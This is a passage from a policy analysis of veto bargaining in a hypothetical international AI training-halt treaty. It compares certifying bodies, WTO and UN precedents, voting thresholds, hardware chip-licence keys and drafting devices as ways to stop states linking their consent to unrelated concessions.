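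B could still invent a safety concern to get its three months, and a short delay can be enough to win a concession, as it was for France over Libya. The rule would also have to stop B from objecting to every step. If the cap rose in ten steps, ten delays of three months would add two and a half years. The treaty could give each member one such objection every two years. A government that used its objection to win a concession on a car tariff would then need allies if it later had a real warning.

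## Independent certification, voting shares and hardware keys

If a higher training cap took effect once a technical body found it safe, a state that wanted a tariff cut would gain less from its vote on the cap and more from influence over that body. Drafters could also lower the number of votes needed to lift a halt, or build the limit into the chips and divide the keys among several countries. These remedies work differently when a state admits that it wants something unrelated (open linkage) than when it hides this (disguised linkage).

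### A certifying body

A certifying body is a technical organisation that determines whether the conditions for relaxing the halt have been met. Its finding could be advisory, like the weapons inspectors' reports on Iraq, or binding unless enough parties voted to overturn it. A binding finding would stop open linkage by a single state, because the other parties would not need its vote. It would also make disguised linkage harder, because the state would have to persuade other governments that the experts were wrong.

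Much depends on what the parties ask the experts. Finke considers having a council estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over about the next 25 years. Governments could easily dispute the answer, because some worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping control, and some are more cautious than others.

A narrower question leaves less to argue about, but the answer can be misleading. The parties might ask, for example, whether a capable system can resist every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A body that relied on the first result would have certified the system too early.

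A blocker could also tamper with the evidence. Finke warns that if the cap could rise only after a period with few AI incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause more of them. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so a few more would be hard to notice.

### Appointments, money and data

A government can disable an independent body without overturning any of its findings. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, by blocking appointments. Filling any of the body's seven seats requires consensus, which the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines as no member at the meeting formally objecting. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

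On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the empty seats on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). By late 2024, 31 appeals were waiting for judges to be appointed, as Pan (2025) notes in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*. The United States added to this backlog in February 2026 by appealing a ruling on its tax credits to the empty body, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

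The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, complaining that its judges had exceeded their powers. That complaint concerns the body itself, so it is a related demand. The case is good evidence that one state can stop a certifying body by blocking appointments, but not that states do so to win unrelated favours.

The United States also used the WTO's budget as leverage, reportedly threatening in November 2019 to block the entire 2020 budget of about 197 million Swiss francs. According to Malay Mail (2019), diplomats responded with a plan to cut the judges' retainers from 791,000 francs to 100,000 and the Appellate Body's operating costs from two million to 100,000. The threat thus put the whole budget at risk to get a 93 per cent cut in about 1.4 per cent of it. Bloomberg reported that the European Union, China, India and Turkey at first refused to support the compromise.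 They could in principle have outvoted the United States, because the WTO's rules allow a two-thirds majority to adopt a budget. But members have made that decision by consensus, as Pan points out, and this custom gave the United States an effective veto.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council adopts the technical body's budget and appoints its Director-General for four years, renewable once. These decisions need consensus, so either the United States or China could leave the post empty or the inspectors unpaid until it got a tariff cut. Neither could dismiss a Director-General alone, but a Director-General who wanted a second term would need both governments' approval and might avoid findings that annoyed either.

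Drafters could avoid much of this by setting better defaults:

- The Director-General serves one longer term and stays until a successor takes over.
- If members cannot agree on a successor within a fixed time, someone else chooses from a list that they approved when they signed.
- If members cannot agree on a budget, last year's continues.

The WTO has a rule like the second of these for its panels, which hear disputes before any appeal. If the two sides cannot agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. So although the United States has been able to empty the appeals court, it cannot stop a panel by rejecting its members.

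Access to data is harder to protect. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can refuse a training run if the developer withholds its code or data, so a developer that wants to train has a reason to cooperate. A state that wants the halt to last has no such reason, and it could prevent the finding by closing one data centre to inspectors. The treaty could raise the cap for every state except the one that refused access, but this would be reckless if inspectors suspected that the closed data centre was hosting a secret training run.

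### The sovereignty objection

Finke expects governments to see a binding expert council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. The United States objects to the Appellate Body on similar grounds. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls limits on the judges' power "vital to U.S. sovereignty" because they protect the country from rules Congress has not approved.

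A finding that raised a training cap would be less intrusive in one respect, because it would permit training without requiring anyone to do it. But a government that still thought the training dangerous would suffer a more serious loss of control than one that had to change a tariff, because it would have to bear a risk that a group of experts, perhaps mostly foreign, had judged acceptable.

Scher and colleagues keep the veto largely for practical reasons. They think no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if joining serves their security and economic interests. The veto probably makes the treaty easier to sign. But because of it, certification under their draft does not prevent linkage, whether open or disguised, though a state would find it harder to justify vetoing a clear finding.

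### How many states it takes to block

A treaty could let a majority of governments lift the halt instead of giving experts the final decision. If lifting needs *k* votes out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by voting no or staying away. The table shows this for a council of fifteen. The last column gives the number of other members who would have to join three who honestly think resuming is unsafe to block it.

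| Votes needed to lift | Members needed to block | Others needed if three honestly object |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | None |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |

Under a ten-vote rule, a state that wanted a tariff cut would need five partners to prolong the halt if everyone else thought resuming was safe. The six would be difficult to hold together, because the government that wanted to resume would need to win over only one of them. Each would know that the first to settle might get something and the other five nothing, so they would tend to undercut one another.

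A majority rule stops a lone state from using open or disguised linkage when the case for lifting the halt is clear, but much less reliably when the evidence is mixed. If five members had honest doubts, a single state seeking favours could hide among them and decide the outcome. Lowering the number of votes needed to lift the halt would help against such states, but it would also make it easier to overrule members with honest doubts.

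None of this helps if the United States and China must both agree. If a treaty requires ten votes out of fifteen "including the United States and China", either country can still block the increase alone. In a council of only those two, the voting rule must either let each country block the end of the halt or let each lift the halt without the other.

Large states would probably insist on a veto. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that without one, other members could combine to restrict a type of chip used mainly by one country, or to force a leading country to share its technology. They add that states might accept being outvoted if they were uncertain who would end up in the minority.

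However, both of those fears concern new restrictions. A treaty could let the United States and China keep a veto over tightening the halt but not over loosening it. The leading state might accept this, since it would mostly want the cap to rise. The trailing state would probably refuse, because it fears a higher cap.

A compromise would be to require two vetoes to block a decision. *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto*, by Peters, describes a 2013 paper that included this among its ideas for reforming the UN Security Council. Under such a rule, France would have needed another permanent member's support to delay the end of the Libya sanctions, while the United States and Britain could still have kept those on Iraq. The change has made no progress because all five permanent members would have to ratify it as an amendment to the UN Charter. A new AI treaty would not face that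 obstacle, but it would need at least three veto holders. With only two, both would have to veto a decision to block it, so either could lift the halt alone.

A majority rule also works only if members are willing to use it. Pan argues that the WTO's General Council could lawfully appoint appeal judges by majority vote. More than three quarters of the members want the seats filled, but they have not tried this. Some fear setting a precedent against consensus or losing leverage for reforms, and a vote might alienate the United States further. Pan suggests appointing fewer than seven judges to show that the vote is an emergency measure. Members of an AI council might be just as reluctant to outvote a great power, especially one that could respond by leaving.

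### Keys built into chips

Some researchers propose enforcing limits on AI through the chips it runs on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stops working unless it has recently received permission. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A circuit sends out a random number and receives a licence, a digitally signed reply valid only for that number. The licence adds to the allowance, and each operation reduces it. When none is left, the circuit stops doing a task that the rest of the chip depends on. Petrie prefers this to a remote off switch because no signal can reliably reach a hidden chip that is offline.

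*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar licences, issued by a regulator, that expire after a specified amount of computation. Under an international agreement, several countries could hold the keys. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign jointly, mainly so that a single stolen key would be useless.

Aarne and Petrie examine what such an agreement might look like. Each chip would carry a set of rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. It would accept new rules only if they were signed by certain states or groups of states, called approvers. In the basic version, every approver must sign. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and the chip then locks down, so nobody can keep using old rules.

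A state with a key could refuse to sign a higher cap, which is the reverse veto. It could also refuse to sign anything. Once the current rules expired, chips everywhere would then stop, including those that run existing models. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could let approvers "extract excessive concessions".

By a rough calculation, the second threat could be worth much more than the first. In the first bargaining example, state A paid state B 4 a month to consent to resumption. Suppose that keeping existing chips running is worth 100 a month to A and 40 to B. If the chips stop unless both sign, dividing the gains equally, as before, would have A pay B 30 a month. Refusing to sign would also stop B's own chips, which limits the threat. But if B had secretly found a way around the locks, it could keep its own chips running while A's sat idle.

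Locked chips would also make the halt harder to leave. A state that withdrew from an ordinary treaty could start training on the chips it had, but a state with locked chips would first have to break the locks or manufacture new chips without them. This helps enforcement, but it also weakens the threat of withdrawal, which is one of the few limits on what a blocker can demand.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the approvers extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, no approver could shut down the chips alone. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old, looser ones for its own data centres. This risk matters less when the new rules are looser, because nobody gains by staying under the old, stricter ones. If an extension required a majority and there were only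 three approvers, two could threaten the third.

An extension only keeps the existing cap, though, so B could still demand a favour for signing a higher one. Preventing that requires a different signature rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that updates could require signatures from *k* of *n* parties, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. The number required could vary with the kind of update. If any three of five approvers could raise the cap, it would take three to block an increase. The chips would accept any three signatures regardless of custom, so the members could not revert to consensus as the WTO's have. But if the American and Chinese signatures were both compulsory, each country would have its veto back.

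The manufacturer could instead set the cap to expire on a fixed date, while permission to run the chip continued. No one could then prolong the halt by withholding a signature. This would be a sunset clause in hardware, and states could bargain over its renewal in the same way.

A more modest safeguard is a baseline set of rules that chips return to when their current rules expire. The baseline might allow small computations and models that the approvers had already judged safe. A refusal to sign would then do less harm, and A would concede less to avoid it. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

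Aarne and Petrie observe that the leverage from a veto could help states that are behind negotiate for a slower pace or access to technology, and that some people would welcome a way to force the leaders to share AI's benefits. This is a reasonable argument for giving those states a key. But the chip checks only whether signatures are present, not why one is missing, so a government could also use its key to demand lower car tariffs. Hardware keys alone prevent neither open nor disguised linkage, and a *k*-of-*n* rule prevents only what a majority vote would.

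### What drafters can write down

Several cheaper devices would leave the veto in place and try to change how states use it.

| Device | Open linkage | Disguised linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of conditions | Stops it only if members must vote yes once the conditions are met | Does not stop it |
| Ban on added conditions | Makes it a breach of the treaty | Does not stop it |
| Written reasons for refusal | Discourages it | Does not stop it, but gives others a claim to check |
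| Decision deadline | Limits it if the cap rises when time runs out | The same |
| Separate forum from trade talks | Makes it less convenient | Does not stop it |
| Side payments settled at entry | Does not stop it alone | Does not stop it alone |

A closed list works best with an explicit duty to vote for the increase, which would settle the question that divided the judges in the 1948 UN admissions case. A further rule would then forbid members to add conditions. Trade law has a mild version of such a ban. Under the WTO's dispute rules, complaints and counter-complaints about distinct matters "should not be linked", but that provision sets no penalty. A ban in an AI treaty would at least let other governments call a demand for tariff cuts a breach, and perhaps retaliate lawfully. A state that expected this would have a strong reason to talk about safety instead of tariffs.

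Requiring written reasons would make that state explain its safety concern. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from a rule the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2022, which 83 countries sponsored after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of a Security Council veto to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The country that cast the veto may speak first. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.

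The first debate, in June 2022, followed Russian and Chinese vetoes of a resolution on North Korea's missile launches. At least eleven states called the occasion historic or used similar words. The second concerned Russia's veto of aid deliveries into Syria. The third, in October, followed Russia's veto of a resolution condemning the referendums it had staged in occupied Ukraine. For that debate, the Security Council sent a single page that listed the documents and gave the already well-known reason the resolution had failed, which was that a permanent member voted against it.

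The rule has not stopped self-interested vetoes, and Russia blocked Syrian aid again in July 2023. It also added little information, since, as Peters notes, Council members already explained their vetoes in public. Peters still sees some value in making a government defend itself before every UN member. The shame may make a veto slightly less attractive, and a government that has to give reasons must appeal to the general interest, even if hypocritically.

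The drawback of that hypocrisy in an AI halt is that a government that has to give a respectable reason will disguise its demand. But a stated reason can be tested. If B claims that a particular safety test was too weak, the certifying body can repeat the test and publish the result, and B must then accept it or find another objection. The UN has no technical body to do this for vetoes, so written reasons could probably achieve more under an AI treaty than they have at the UN.

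A deadline matters only if missing it has a consequence. At the WTO meeting of November 24, Brazil asked for a panel to examine American tariffs, and the United States objected. Under the dispute rules, that objection can delay the panel only until the next meeting where Brazil asks for it. The WTO must then create the panel unless every member agrees not to. On the same day, the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which it can do indefinitely. If a council had to vote on a higher cap within 60 days but kept the old cap when the vote failed, the deadline would only give the blocker a regular date to repeat its demand.

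A separate forum would keep tariff negotiators such as Scott Bessent out of the council that decides on the cap. If scientists and security officials ran the council, someone would have to carry a demand for tariff cuts between departments, and more people would know about it, although presidents could still agree to such a deal in one telephone call.

Settling side payments at entry would suit a state that expects to lose from resumption, because the treaty could promise it chips or trade access on the day the cap rises and so cover its loss without a new negotiation. In the second version of the first bargaining example, resumption was worth 10 a month to A and minus 2 to B, and A had to pay B 6. If the treaty already promises B 3 a month from A once training resumes, B gains 1 from resumption and A gains 7. But if B keeps its veto and the two again divide the joint gain of 8 equally, A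 must pay another 3, which brings the total back to 6. The promise therefore saves A nothing unless the treaty also prevents B from asking again.
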